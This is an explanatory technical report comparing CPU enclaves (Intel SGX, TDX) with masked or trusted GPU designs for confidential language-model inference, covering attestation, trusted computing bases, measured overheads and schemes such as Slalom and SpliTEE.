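# CPU Enclaves or Trusted GPUs for Confidential Deep Learning: Attack Surface, Throughput and Threat Assumptions

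## What must be trusted when a neural network runs on someone else's machine

Confidential deep learning means running a neural network on someone else's computer while hiding the data, the model or both from whoever controls that computer. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit over a network, but a program normally has to decrypt the file before working on it, and then anyone with enough control of the machine can read it. Confidential computing, the broader field, tries to prevent this with protections in the hardware. Most phones already contain a small version, which guards the face template that unlocks them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the cloud version as a more recent addition to server processors such as Intel's Xeon and AMD's EPYC.

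### The hospital, the model owner and the cloud

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patient records but has neither a model nor the machines to run one. It sends the records to a model that a software company trained and a cloud company hosts. The hospital is the data owner, the software company is the model owner and the cloud company is the service provider.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, sets out what each party wants. The hospital wants to hide the records, and the model's answers about them, from both the model owner and the service provider. The model owner wants to hide the model's architecture and its weights, the numbers produced by training. The service provider wants to host the system and be able to assure its customers that it cannot look inside. A system can hide the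 data without hiding the model, or the reverse. A company that runs its own model on its own machines is both model owner and service provider, so the hospital deals with only one other party.

Both the data and the model are worth stealing. Patient records fall under laws such as HIPAA, the American health-privacy statute. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidential LLM Inference* that merely training another model on stolen health records would endanger patients, because outsiders could query that model to reconstruct names, addresses and full medical histories. They estimate that training and fine-tuning a model costs its owner tens of millions of dollars.

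An ordinary cloud does not protect the records or the model's weights from the people who run it. The operating system can read the memory of every program running on it, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. A dishonest administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, can therefore copy the records and weights from memory. Encrypting them beforehand protects them only until the neural network runs, because they must be decrypted for its calculations.

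Homomorphic encryption is the exception because it lets a server compute on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the client can read. It is not yet an alternative for large models because each encrypted operation takes far more computation than a plain one. Noise also builds up in the encrypted numbers, and the server must repeatedly clear it with a computationally heavy refresh step.

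That judgement still held at the end of 2026, though by a smaller margin. In 2025 Chrapek and colleagues put the slowdown at up to 10,000 times. In February 2026 *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reported running a model with eight billion parameters on encrypted data, taking just under 100 seconds to produce each token (a word or a piece of one). On 30 November *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) announced a public preview from the company Belfort that runs a model of the same size at about two tokens a second on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. But Belfort's *Current limitations* restricts prompts to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, which is too short for many patient records. The preview serves one user at a time, is suitable only for test data, and gives the client no proof that the server ran the right model. The largest current models are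 also much bigger, with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. In the three-party case, the set-up in *Cachemir* keeps the hospital's data secret but does not hide the owner's model from the cloud, because the server holds the weights unencrypted.

Secure multiparty computation, which splits a calculation among several machines so that none of them has access to the inputs, is also slow. Allen and colleagues cite a figure of about five minutes per token for a model with seven billion parameters.

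### Enclaves and attestation

The practical route goes through the processor. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or alter, and which can prove what it runs. The protected area itself is an enclave. (The word has another sense. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, notes that elsewhere it can mean a physically separate component with its own processor and memory. An enclave in confidential computing shares both with the untrusted system around it, and the sharing is one reason why information can leak through timing.)

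The processor blocks outside software, including the operating system and the hypervisor, from accessing the enclave's memory. Most of that memory sits in separate modules on the circuit board, so the processor also encrypts whatever the enclave writes there, including the patient records, and decrypts it inside the chip when the enclave reads it back.

The first version of Intel's enclave technology used a tree of checksums to detect tampering with encrypted memory. Allen and colleagues explain that later server versions dropped the tree and adopted deterministic encryption, in which repeated plaintext produces repeated ciphertext. This let Intel and AMD protect terabytes of memory with little loss of speed, but somewhat reduced resistance to attackers with physical access to the memory modules.

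The program in the enclave, unlike the data, is usually not secret. ANSSI notes that the processor needs it unencrypted to start it. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, the enclave therefore starts as a generic loader with no records or weights. The owners of the records and weights send them later, and need a way to decide when it is safe to do so.

Attestation provides it. This is a signed hardware report of what is running, which a remote party checks before sending secrets. For the hospital it could go as follows:

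1. The hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software as it loads.
2. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and obtains a report that contains both the fingerprint and the public key. A key that traces back to the hardware signs the report.
3. The hospital checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker's certificate and that the fingerprint belongs to the program it expects.
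4. The hospital encrypts the records so that only the holder of the private key, the enclave, can open them.
5. The model owner's key server makes the same checks before it releases the key that decrypts the weights.

*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard names for the roles. The enclave's side is the attester, the hospital is the relying party, and a verifier compares the report with reference values. If the verifier is a separate service, the hospital depends on that service too.

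An attestation report identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is harmless. A loader that copied every record into a log file would still produce a valid report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all three parties to be able to read the loader's source code, rebuild it, and compare the result with the published binary. Unless the hospital makes these checks, it must trust the model owner's word that the program has no extra function that reveals the hospital's data, no matter how good the hardware is.

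### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything whose failure would break the protection. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, defines it as the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. For remote machines, the TCB must also include the signing authorities, because a remote user, such as a hospital, checks a signature instead of inspecting the cloud's processor. Anyone who obtained the signing key could produce the same signature for a machine with no protection at all.

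Here, "trusted" describes the parts of a system that can do damage. A TEE removes the hypervisor and the host's operating system from the list of what the hospital must trust, but the chip maker stays on it. Allen and colleagues observe that nothing in the attestation protocol would prevent a manufacturer from colluding with a spy agency to issue valid reports for a fake enclave. They add that the cloud company must still keep intruders away from the hardware, because the designers of server TEEs had software attacks in mind. The hospital therefore still relies on the service provider, which it set out not to trust, for physical security.

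### One process or a whole virtual machine

Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) protects a single running program, or process. Intel's later TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential VM. The two kinds of enclave put very different amounts of software into the trusted computing base (TCB).

Code in an SGX enclave cannot directly ask the operating system to read a file or open a connection, because the operating system is outside the enclave and may be hostile. Developers at first had to divide their programs by hand into a secure and an insecure part. Now they often run the program on a library operating system, a thin layer that intercepts the program's requests and handles them safely. Gramine is an open-source example. With Gramine, the software in the TCB is little more than Gramine itself and the program.

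A confidential VM contains a complete guest operating system, usually Linux, with all its services. Existing programs run in it unchanged, and its memory is not limited by a fixed enclave size. *OTRO* (2026) mentions several terabytes. Chrapek and colleagues, who ran language models in both, found TDX considerably easier to work with. However, the hospital must trust the whole guest operating system, and a mistake in any of its many components could let an attacker in.

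It also becomes harder to say what the hospital is trusting. Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues explain in *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning* that the hardware in a plain confidential VM fingerprints only the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. Extending the fingerprint to the kernel requires extra mechanisms, and covering every application is difficult.

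Administrators with legitimate access can also get inside a confidential VM. Schambach and colleagues give the example of Kubernetes, software that cloud companies use to launch and manage programs across many machines. The hardware shuts out the hypervisor, but a provider's Kubernetes administrator with full rights can still open a command line inside the VM and act as its most privileged user. To prevent this, the researchers rebuild something like SGX inside the VM. An added kernel module takes the fingerprint of the individual application, only an application that passes the check receives the keys, and the guest kernel no longer permits memory dumps. The guest operating system's place in the TCB therefore depends partly on configuration, and running a model in a confidential VM does not by itself keep the provider's administrators out.

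### Why the accelerator is the difficulty

Everything so far concerns the CPU, but most deep learning runs on GPUs. A neural network alternates between multiplying by large matrices of weights and applying simple functions to the results. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, a common size in language models, multiplying one token's vector by a square weight matrix takes about 16.8 million multiplications, while the simple function that follows needs only 4,096 evaluations. Nearly all the work is therefore matrix multiplication, which splits into many independent pieces that GPUs are designed to compute in parallel.

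GPUs also move data faster, which matters because a model that writes one token at a time has to reread its weights from memory for each token. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second for NVIDIA's H100. One of the server processors that Chrapek and colleagues used has eight modules of 4,800-megahertz memory, which works out to about 0.3 terabytes a second. A CPU enclave therefore starts with less bandwidth, even before any slowdown from protection.

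The GPU is a separate device, and the CPU's memory encryption does not protect data sent to it over the PCIe bus. Guo and colleagues recall that confidential computing at first treated every device other than the CPU as untrusted. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that with an ordinary GPU, an untrusted hypervisor can observe the data passing between the CPU and GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that even if nobody tapped the bus, debugging features such as memory dumps and performance counters could expose the records and weights in the GPU's own memory. Even with a flawless CPU enclave, a hospital using an ordinary GPU would leave its records unprotected while the model processes them.

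Engineers have taken three approaches, which differ in what must be trusted. The CPU-only design runs the whole network inside a CPU enclave. The untrusted-GPU design leaves the GPU outside the trusted computing base (TCB), so the enclave sends it only arithmetic on masked values and checks the results. In the trusted-GPU design, a GPU with its own protections joins the TCB of a confidential VM and computes on plaintext.

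The hospital must trust different things in each design. The CPU-only design can require trusting the least, if the enclave is a single process, but it gives up the GPU's speed. The untrusted-GPU design adds no trusted hardware, but secrecy then depends on the mathematics of the mask as well as on the enclave. The trusted-GPU design adds the GPU, its firmware and its maker's signing keys. It also adds a guest operating system, because the protections on NVIDIA's H100 work only with a host that has TDX or SEV-SNP.

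Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an arrangement outside the three designs, in which the CPU or the hypervisor reserves an ordinary GPU for the enclave's sole use, but data travels to the GPU unencrypted. They say this arrangement is not airtight.

The vocabulary in this field is loose. Chrapek and colleagues describe running models "entirely within CPU and GPU TEEs", and Guo and colleagues describe a "unified TEE" across the two processors. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) credits confidential GPUs with securely executing entire large models. Some authors would call all of these approaches full enclave execution. From here on, this report uses that phrase only for the CPU-only design, because a GPU inside the boundary changes what the hospital has to trust.

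## Running the whole network inside a CPU enclave

The CPU-only design runs slower than one that uses a GPU, but it removes the need to trust a GPU. The loss of speed is much smaller today than it was in 2018.

### From 128 megabytes to terabytes

In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) tested the CPU-only design on the SGX processors of the time, which reserved 128 megabytes of memory for enclaves. The weights of VGG16, one of the image-recognition networks they tested, take up 550 megabytes. When an enclave outgrows the reserved memory, the processor moves pages (small fixed-size blocks of memory) to ordinary memory. The processor encrypts each page before moving it, then decrypts and checks the page when the program needs it again. Neural networks are close to the worst case for this because they go through all their weights for every input.

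Besides its memory limits, SGX existed only on desktop processors, and Tramèr and Boneh got no noticeable speed-up from running a network on several threads. They reported that an unprotected GPU had at least 50 times the enclave's throughput, so they sent masked arithmetic to the GPU, which is the untrusted-GPU design. They expected TEEs to be at least ten times less efficient than the best unprotected hardware for modern machine learning.

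Intel later brought SGX to server processors with a much larger reserved area. Chrapek and colleagues ran a model with seven billion parameters in SGX and lost only about 5% of its speed. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill 14 gigabytes, and constant paging would have slowed the model by far more than 5%. *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2025) still gives SGX's capacity as about one gigabyte, which therefore cannot be right for current servers. Confidential VMs removed the fixed limit and can protect terabytes.

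The other change was that Intel added Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), circuits that multiply blocks of matrices directly, to its recent server processors. AMX handles bfloat16, a two-byte format for fractional numbers, and int8, which stores each number as a one-byte integer. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which AMX made language models two to six times faster. People running an enclave can use AMX without trusting another device, because the circuits are part of a processor they already have to trust.

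### What protection costs on one processor

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich presented the most thorough measurements of this design at an IEEE symposium in October 2025. They ran Meta's open Llama2 language models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One of their two machines had two 32-core Xeon Gold 6530 processors, and the other had two 60-core Xeon Platinum 8580 processors.

The researchers compared four set-ups: the bare machine, an ordinary virtual machine, a TDX confidential VM, and an SGX enclave with Gramine as its library operating system. The ordinary virtual machine is a useful control because it separates the overhead of virtualisation from that of protection. In the basic test, most prompts were 1,024 tokens long and the answers were 128. The researchers measured latency, the wait for the next token, with one prompt at a time, and throughput, in tokens per second, with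 a batch of six prompts.

Overhead here means the loss of speed from switching protection on, measured against the same device with protection off. With the model on a single processor, the results were:

| Comparison | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine against bare machine | 1.82–5.38% |
| SGX against bare machine | 4.80–6.15% |
| TDX against bare machine | 5.51–10.68% |
| TDX against ordinary virtual machine | 3.02–7.01% |

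Protection itself therefore adds about the same overhead in SGX and TDX. TDX looks slower because its total also includes the overhead of virtualisation. *Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) points out that most cloud customers already incur that overhead, so the last row is the better estimate of how much performance a hospital renting a virtual machine would lose by switching to a confidential one.

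The ETH study's results warrant some caution, partly because Intel supplied hardware and some of the funding, and several Intel Labs researchers co-wrote its forerunner, *Fortify Your Foundations*. The ETH researchers also left out the most extreme token times, about 0.64% of the samples, which they attributed to variability in memory encryption. Their percentages therefore describe the usual token and would not show an occasional stall. To check that Llama2, which dates from 2023, was still representative, they repeated the test on Llama3 8B and four other models of six to seven billion parameters, and found overheads of 3.1–13.1%.

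*SpliTEE* (2026), which proposes a way to share the work with an untrusted GPU, also tests a three-billion-parameter Llama model on one machine. The unprotected CPU was 13 times slower than the GPU on average, and TDX was 14 times slower. Those rounded figures imply a TDX overhead of about 8%. Nearly all of the slowdown therefore came from using a CPU instead of a GPU, and Tramèr and Boneh's factor of ten still held in this test.

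### Where the time goes

Most of the unavoidable overhead comes from memory encryption, because the processor has to decrypt the weights every time it rereads them for a new token. Chrapek and colleagues timed each part of the model under TDX and found that the decoder blocks, the repeated layers that make up most of a language model, took 99.9% of the time. Within these blocks, protection added the most time to self-attention, in which each token draws on earlier ones, and to a multiplication in the feed-forward part that follows. Both operations move a lot of data. The normalisation steps had higher percentage overheads but took only 3% of a block's time.

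Using int8 halves the size of the weights and cut the wait for each token almost in half. In TDX, it reduced the throughput overhead but increased the latency overhead. The researchers suggest that throughput benefits because there is less data to move. The delay that protection adds to each memory access does not shrink, however, so it takes up a larger share of the shorter wait.

Address translation adds further overhead in a virtual machine. The guest operating system maps each program's data to addresses it treats as physical memory, and the host maps those addresses to real locations. The processor keeps recent translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer, and has to look up any that are missing. Larger pages reduce these lookups because each translation covers more memory. The 14 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example need 14 translations with one-gigabyte pages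 and about 6,700 with two-megabyte pages.

TDX used two-megabyte pages even when the researchers had reserved one-gigabyte pages for it. To measure the effect, they ran an ordinary virtual machine with each page size, and the smaller pages made it 3.19–5.20% slower. The page-size limit comes from the software they tested, so a later version could remove it without weakening the protection.

Leaving the enclave is also slow, but a language model seldom has to, because generating tokens requires no disk or network access once the weights are in memory. When a program in SGX reads a file, the processor saves the enclave's state, clears its caches and hands control to the operating system outside. Gramine avoids some of these exits by handling requests inside the enclave. Exits are also slow in TDX. Intel explains that its TDX module saves and scrubs the processor's state whenever control passes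 to the hypervisor, then restores it afterwards, so the switch takes longer than in an ordinary virtual machine.

Chrapek and colleagues found that the virtual machine's definition file, which sets how virtual cores map to real ones and how much memory the machine gets, affected speed more than turning on TDX did. Sub-NUMA clustering, a processor setting that splits one processor's memory into several regions, normally helps machine learning. The TEE drivers did not support it, however, and with it on, the overhead rose from about 5% to 42%.

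A hospital would probably need to run more than the model in its enclave. To answer a question about a patient, a system might first search the records and add the relevant ones to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Chrapek and colleagues ran the whole process in TDX, including an Elasticsearch database, and found it 6–7% slower. The overhead can be lower for some work on AMD's confidential VMs. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports an overhead below 3% for a small database held entirely in memory.

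### The penalty for a second processor

Large servers usually have two processors, each in its own socket and with its own memory. Either processor can use the other's memory, but only through a slower link between the sockets, an arrangement called non-uniform memory access (NUMA). Programs therefore run best when each processor works mainly on data in its own memory.

When Chrapek and colleagues spread a model over both sockets, the TDX overhead rose to 12.11–23.81% compared with the bare machine. SGX overheads reached 230%, so a token could take more than three times as long.

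Part of the overhead is inherent, since the processors encrypt and check everything that crosses the link between them. The rest came from the drivers. The TDX driver did not apply the researchers' settings for which memory each part of the virtual machine should use. SGX presented all the memory to the program as a single region, so all the program's data could end up in memory attached to one processor while half its threads ran on the other.

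The controls suggest that encryption caused the smaller part of TDX's slowdown on two sockets. An ordinary virtual machine with two-megabyte pages also slowed down there, and TDX performed only 4–10% worse than that machine. Better drivers could therefore recover much of the lost speed.

### Why batches help

A server can process several prompts together, fetching each layer's weights once and applying them to every prompt in the batch. With one prompt, the model from the earlier example reads 14 gigabytes of weights for each token it produces. With 64 prompts, it reads the same 14 gigabytes for 64 tokens, or about 0.2 gigabytes per token. The arithmetic per token stays the same. Because the time spent on encryption depends on how much data the processor moves, encryption takes up a smaller share of the total time.

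The measurements on the 60-core processors fit this explanation. In int8, the TDX throughput overhead fell from 9–11% at small batches to 6% or less at a batch of 64. In bfloat16, it fell from 7–10% at small batches to 4–7% at around 512 prompts, and was lowest at a batch of 64, at 2%. Latency improved less clearly, partly because the researchers measured it on two sockets, where larger batches also send more data across the link between them.

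Longer prompts also lowered the overhead, up to about 2,048 tokens, after which it rose again. A language model stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache and rereads them for each new token. With long enough prompts, this cache outgrows the processor's fast internal memory, and the processor again has to wait for data.

AMX helps most when there is a lot of arithmetic to do. In bfloat16 it improved performance by only 1–4% at the smallest batches, but by hundreds of percent at large ones. It also reduced the TDX overhead, by up to 30% for latency. Running int8 without AMX carried a latency penalty of up to 1,700%, but this had little to do with enclaves, because Intel's software had no int8 code for the processor's older vector instructions.

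Batching helps a cloud company with many simultaneous users far more than a hospital that sends one record at a time. It also makes each user wait longer for each token, although the server produces more tokens in total.

### What size of model is usable

A CPU can be too slow even when the enclave adds little overhead. Chrapek and colleagues tested whether a model could produce a token within 200 milliseconds, about the time a person takes to read a word at 300 words a minute. On one processor, the 7B and 13B models were comfortably faster than this in both SGX and TDX. The 70B model, which they report did not fit in one socket's memory, was too slow.

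Memory bandwidth explains most of this. One Xeon Gold 6530 can read at most about 0.3 terabytes a second, so reading the 7B model's 14 gigabytes of bfloat16 weights takes about 46 milliseconds. That limits a single user to roughly 22 tokens a second, or about 12 with the 13B model. The 70B model has 140 gigabytes of weights and would take about 230 milliseconds per token with both processors reading at full speed and sharing the work perfectly, so it would miss the standard even without enclave protection.

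These are ceilings, and other researchers have measured much lower speeds inside TDX:

| Measurement | Virtual machine | Model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 62 cores | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B, 4-bit | 25.67 |
| Dong and colleagues | 62 cores | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B, 4-bit | 6.42 |
| Li and colleagues | 8 virtual cores | Qwen3, 4B, 4-bit | 3.33 |
| Li and colleagues | 8 virtual cores | Llama 3.1, 8B, 4-bit | 1.98 |

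All four models were quantized, meaning their weights were stored in fewer bits. Dong and colleagues found that going from 16 bits to 4 made the 1.5B model almost three times faster than its 16-bit speed of 8.89 tokens a second. Their comparison of TDX with an unprotected CPU is less useful. TDX was more than twice as fast for the small models, a result they attribute to TDX's configuration. Encryption cannot speed up a calculation, so the two set-ups must have differed in something besides protection.

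The choice of software also matters, and a poor choice can reduce speed far more than the enclave does. Dong and colleagues used the same model of processor as one of the ETH machines, but their 16-bit 7B model produced only about 2.15 tokens a second, while the ETH team's stayed well above five. Dong and colleagues used Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. The ETH team compared several programs and chose Intel's extension to PyTorch, which makes full use of AMX. The next best, vLLM, was 50% slower.

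*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a service for two parties who do not trust each other, built on small confidential VMs rented from Google Cloud. A client supplies the prompt, and a specialist company supplies a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that tunes a public model for a particular job. Each checks the enclave's attestation before sending its secrets. In figures from November 2026, the checks and the encrypted connection added about a quarter of a second to a request that took 11 seconds on average with the 8B model.

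They also found memory and maintenance demands that a speed test would not measure. Four-bit weights for an 8B model take up roughly five gigabytes, but the running service needed 24 at its peak, and the virtual machine used 29 of its 32. Anyone who includes a whole guest operating system in the TCB also has to approve its updates. When an automatic update changed three entries in the guest's boot loader, the verifier correctly withheld the decryption key until the researchers had checked the new version.

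Li and colleagues conclude that a CPU enclave suits work that doesn't need an immediate response, such as extracting data, reviewing documents for compliance or drafting minutes. For live conversation, they recommend it only with their smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. They think an 8B model needs a protected GPU, which produced 72.45 tokens a second in the same test. However, their CPU test used only eight virtual cores, and the ETH results show that a full server processor can run a 13B model fast enough for conversation.

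Reading speed is also a lenient standard. Many current models generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and at five tokens a second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take almost seven minutes. In the *SpliTEE* tests, a four-billion-parameter model in TDX took almost 83 seconds per prompt to generate 800 tokens.

Long prompts are harder still for a CPU. The model processes all of a prompt's tokens together, so reading the prompt depends on computing power, whereas writing an answer depends mainly on memory bandwidth. In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare NVIDIA's H20 GPU with a modern server processor. The GPU has about eight times the memory bandwidth (4 terabytes a second against 0.5) but some 120 times the computing power (145 trillion operations a second against 1.2 trillion). The CPU figure appears to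 leave out matrix circuits such as AMX, which would narrow the gap considerably. The CPU's disadvantage is greatest for tasks with a long prompt and a short answer, such as summarizing a long medical history.

Mixture-of-experts models suit CPUs better. They divide many of their weights into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. The machine has to hold every weight in memory but reads only some of them for each token, which works well on a server that can have a lot of memory, even if that memory is slow. LMSYS (2025), a research organisation, published an account by Intel engineers of running DeepSeek R1, a very large mixture-of-experts model that would normally need eight or sixteen high-end accelerators, on a single machine with Xeon 6 processors and AMX. The hardware site ServeTheHome ran the model's full 671 billion parameters, which occupied 1.27 terabytes,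 on two AMD EPYC 9965 processors at about 1.9 tokens a second.

Neither test used a TEE, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test inside a CPU enclave. ETH Zurich's single-processor overheads would be a poor guide to the result, because a model of more than a terabyte is likely to occupy the memory of both sockets, where TDX lost 12–24% and SGX became impractical.

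## Using a GPU without trusting it

The untrusted-GPU design sends masked matrix multiplications to a GPU, which recovers some of the speed lost in the CPU-only design. Tramèr and Boneh introduced the method with Slalom, and later designs build on it.

The method works because matrix multiplication is linear. Adding a random vector to a layer's input shifts the output by an amount that the enclave can compute separately and subtract. This does not work for the simple functions between the layers, which are nonlinear. If the function were squaring, for example, a 5 masked by adding 7 would become 144, and subtracting 7² would leave 95 instead of 25. The enclave therefore computes these functions itself. In VGG16, they made up only about 1.5% of the computation on a single CPU thread.

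### One layer worked by hand

Slalom calculates with whole numbers modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Tramèr and Boneh used a prime of about 16.8 million. This example uses 101, so 113 becomes 12. The layer's weights are W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and its input is x = (5, 6).

1. The enclave quantizes the weights and inputs, turning fractions into integers. Slalom multiplies each number by 256 and rounds it. The numbers in the example are already integers.
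2. Before any data arrives, the enclave draws a random mask, r = (7, 1), and computes rW = (10, 18).
3. When the input arrives, the enclave adds the mask and sends the GPU (12, 7).
4. The GPU multiplies this by W and returns (33, 52).
5. The enclave subtracts (10, 18) and gets (23, 34), which is exactly xW.
6. The enclave checks the answer, applies the layer's non-linear function and moves to the next layer with a new mask.

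The 12 that the GPU receives reveals nothing about the input. It could be a 5 masked with a 7 or a 90 masked with a 23, and every other input is equally possible. Slalom needs whole numbers and a prime modulus because ordinary arithmetic would not hide the input as well. If masks ran from 0 to 100, for example, a masked value of 150 would reveal that the input was at least 50.

A dishonest GPU could still return a wrong answer. The enclave catches this with a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. The enclave holds a secret random vector, s = (2, 5), and has already computed Ws = (12, 26). It multiplies the answer, (23, 34), by s, which gives 23 × 2 + 34 × 5 = 216, or 14 modulo 101. It then multiplies the input, (5, 6), by Ws, which gives 5 × 12 + 6 × 26 = 216, again 14. If the GPU had led the enclave to (23, 35), the first sum would have been 221, or 19 instead of 14, and the enclave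 would have stopped.

If the enclave picks each entry of s at random from a set S of |S| values, a wrong answer passes with probability at most 1/|S|. The false answer above is wrong only in its second entry, so it would pass only if the second entry of s were 0, a chance of 1 in 101. Slalom chooses from about a million values and runs the test twice per layer. For a network of 50 layers, the chance that the enclave misses any error by the GPU is less than 1 in 22 billion.

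The test also takes far less computation than the layer it checks. For a layer 4,096 numbers wide, it takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. The enclave can reuse s, which never leaves it, but it must use a new mask for each input. The GPU sees every masked input, so if two inputs shared a mask, it could subtract one masked input from the other to cancel the mask and learn how the inputs differ.

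### What Slalom gained, and the work it left out

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on a desktop processor with SGX and an NVIDIA Titan XP GPU. They compared its throughput with that of the same network running entirely in the enclave:

| Network | Answers checked | Answers checked and inputs masked |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | up to 20.3 times | 10.7 times |
| MobileNet, modified | 6.4 times | 4.1 times |
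| ResNet, 18 to 152 layers | 6.6–14.4 times | 4.4–9.0 times |

They summarise these results as 6 to 20 times the throughput with checking alone and 4 to 11 times with privacy as well. The modified MobileNet drops one non-linear function so that the enclave can check two steps at once. Checked outsourcing raised the standard version's throughput only 3.6 times, because it does so little arithmetic per layer that checking a result saves less over computing it. VGG16 gained so much partly because the enclave no longer had to hold its 550 megabytes of weights. The data for the checks took up only 36 megabytes, which fitted in the SGX memory of the time.

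The figures for masked inputs leave out step 2. Computing rW is a full matrix multiplication, and the enclave must do it alone because a GPU that knew the mask could remove it. For every input, the enclave must in effect run all the network's linear layers on random numbers beforehand. Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues pointed out in *Slalom at the Carnival* (2024) that this preparation and the later run together take longer than running the whole network in the enclave. The GPU is idle during the preparation, and if requests come too quickly, the enclave runs out of masks.

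They also found that the published Slalom code did the preparation outside the enclave. A comment in the code calls this "obviously insecure" and says it was done for simplicity. The private ResNet tests did not use properly constructed correction terms, so they measured only speed. These prototype shortcuts don't undermine the proof that the method is secure, but they mean that the private results measure how fast Slalom answers once the masks are ready, not the total work.

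Tramèr and Boneh presented the method as suited to data that arrives irregularly and needs quick processing. A hospital that sends its records during the day could let the enclave prepare masks overnight, but a constantly busy cloud service would gain nothing from this.

Bruhns and colleagues propose a repair called Carnival, which gives most of the preparation to the GPU. The GPU multiplies a public collection of random vectors by the weights. The enclave secretly picks some of the vectors and adds them to make a mask, then adds the matching results to get the correction. The enclave does only additions, and the researchers report a speed-up of 2.2 to 11 times. The secrecy of the mask now depends on the difficulty of the subset sum problem, which is to work out which items in a known collection add up to a given total. Cryptographers have long believed this to be hard when the numbers are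 suitably chosen.

Neither version hides the model, because the GPU must multiply by the real weights. This does no harm if the model is public or belongs to the cloud company. In the three-party case, both versions would protect the hospital's records but not the software company's weights.

### Why language models are harder

Slalom's image networks lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy from quantization. The limited number range is a bigger problem for language models. Multiplying two numbers that have each been scaled by 256 gives a result scaled by 65,536, so a prime modulus of 16.8 million leaves room only for results between about −128 and 128. Results outside that range wrap around and are wrong. Later systems use larger primes, which require more bits per number. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, one matrix of an eight-billion-parameter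 model grows from 112 megabytes to 224 for this reason. *SpliTEE* cites an accuracy loss of up to 1.9% in an earlier system for language models, and reports substantial changes in the model's answers in its own tests of an adapted Slalom.

A language model also uses up masks faster than an image classifier, because it needs a new set for every token it reads or writes rather than one set per picture. The matrix just mentioned turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096, and each of the model's 32 layers has one. At four bytes per number, the stored corrections for this matrix alone take up half a megabyte per token across all the layers, or half a gigabyte for a medical record of 1,000 tokens. Each layer has six more matrices. The enclave must also prepare masks for the answer without knowing how long it will be.

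Slalom can compute its corrections in advance because the weights are fixed. In self-attention, the model multiplies two matrices that both come from the prompt, so the enclave can't compute the corrections until the prompt arrives. The model then applies softmax, a non-linear function that turns the scores into proportions. If the enclave does both steps itself, its work grows with the square of the prompt's length, because there is a score for every pair of tokens. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs, and the model scores them many times in every layer.

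*Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEEs and Crypto-protected Accelerators* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes TwinShield, which also sends attention and softmax to the GPU. About 87% of the computation runs there, and the paper reports speeds 4.0 to 6.1 times those of earlier approaches. The remaining 13% runs in the enclave. If time there is proportional to computation, even an infinitely fast GPU could make the model only about 7.7 times faster than the enclave alone.

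TwinShield protects the linear layers with Slalom's masks and protects softmax by multiplying the numbers by secret factors and shuffling them. *SpliTEE* objects that this combination is improvised, has no security proof and may be open to algebraic attacks, but it doesn't demonstrate such an attack.

Their own system keeps attention in the enclave and avoids quantization. It adds random noise to ordinary floating-point numbers and later subtracts the noise's effect. They choose the amount of noise using differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much an output can reveal about any one part of the input, here one token of the prompt.

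Too much noise makes the calculation inaccurate because of rounding. A computer that adds a million to 0.1234567 in 32-bit floating point, then subtracts the million, gets 0.125. The researchers therefore choose a noise level low enough to leave the model's answers unchanged. They also keep one large matrix multiplication per layer in the enclave, because the noise it needs would cause too much rounding error.

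*SpliTEE* ran nearly twice as fast as TDX alone and at most 43% faster than Slalom adapted to language models. In the same tests, TDX was on average 14 times slower than the unprotected GPU, so *SpliTEE*, which combines the two, was still roughly seven times slower than the GPU alone.

The researchers also measured leakage by training a model to reconstruct prompts from the numbers sent to the GPU. The model was almost 80% accurate without noise, but with noise it did not do significantly better than guessing tokens that are common in any text.

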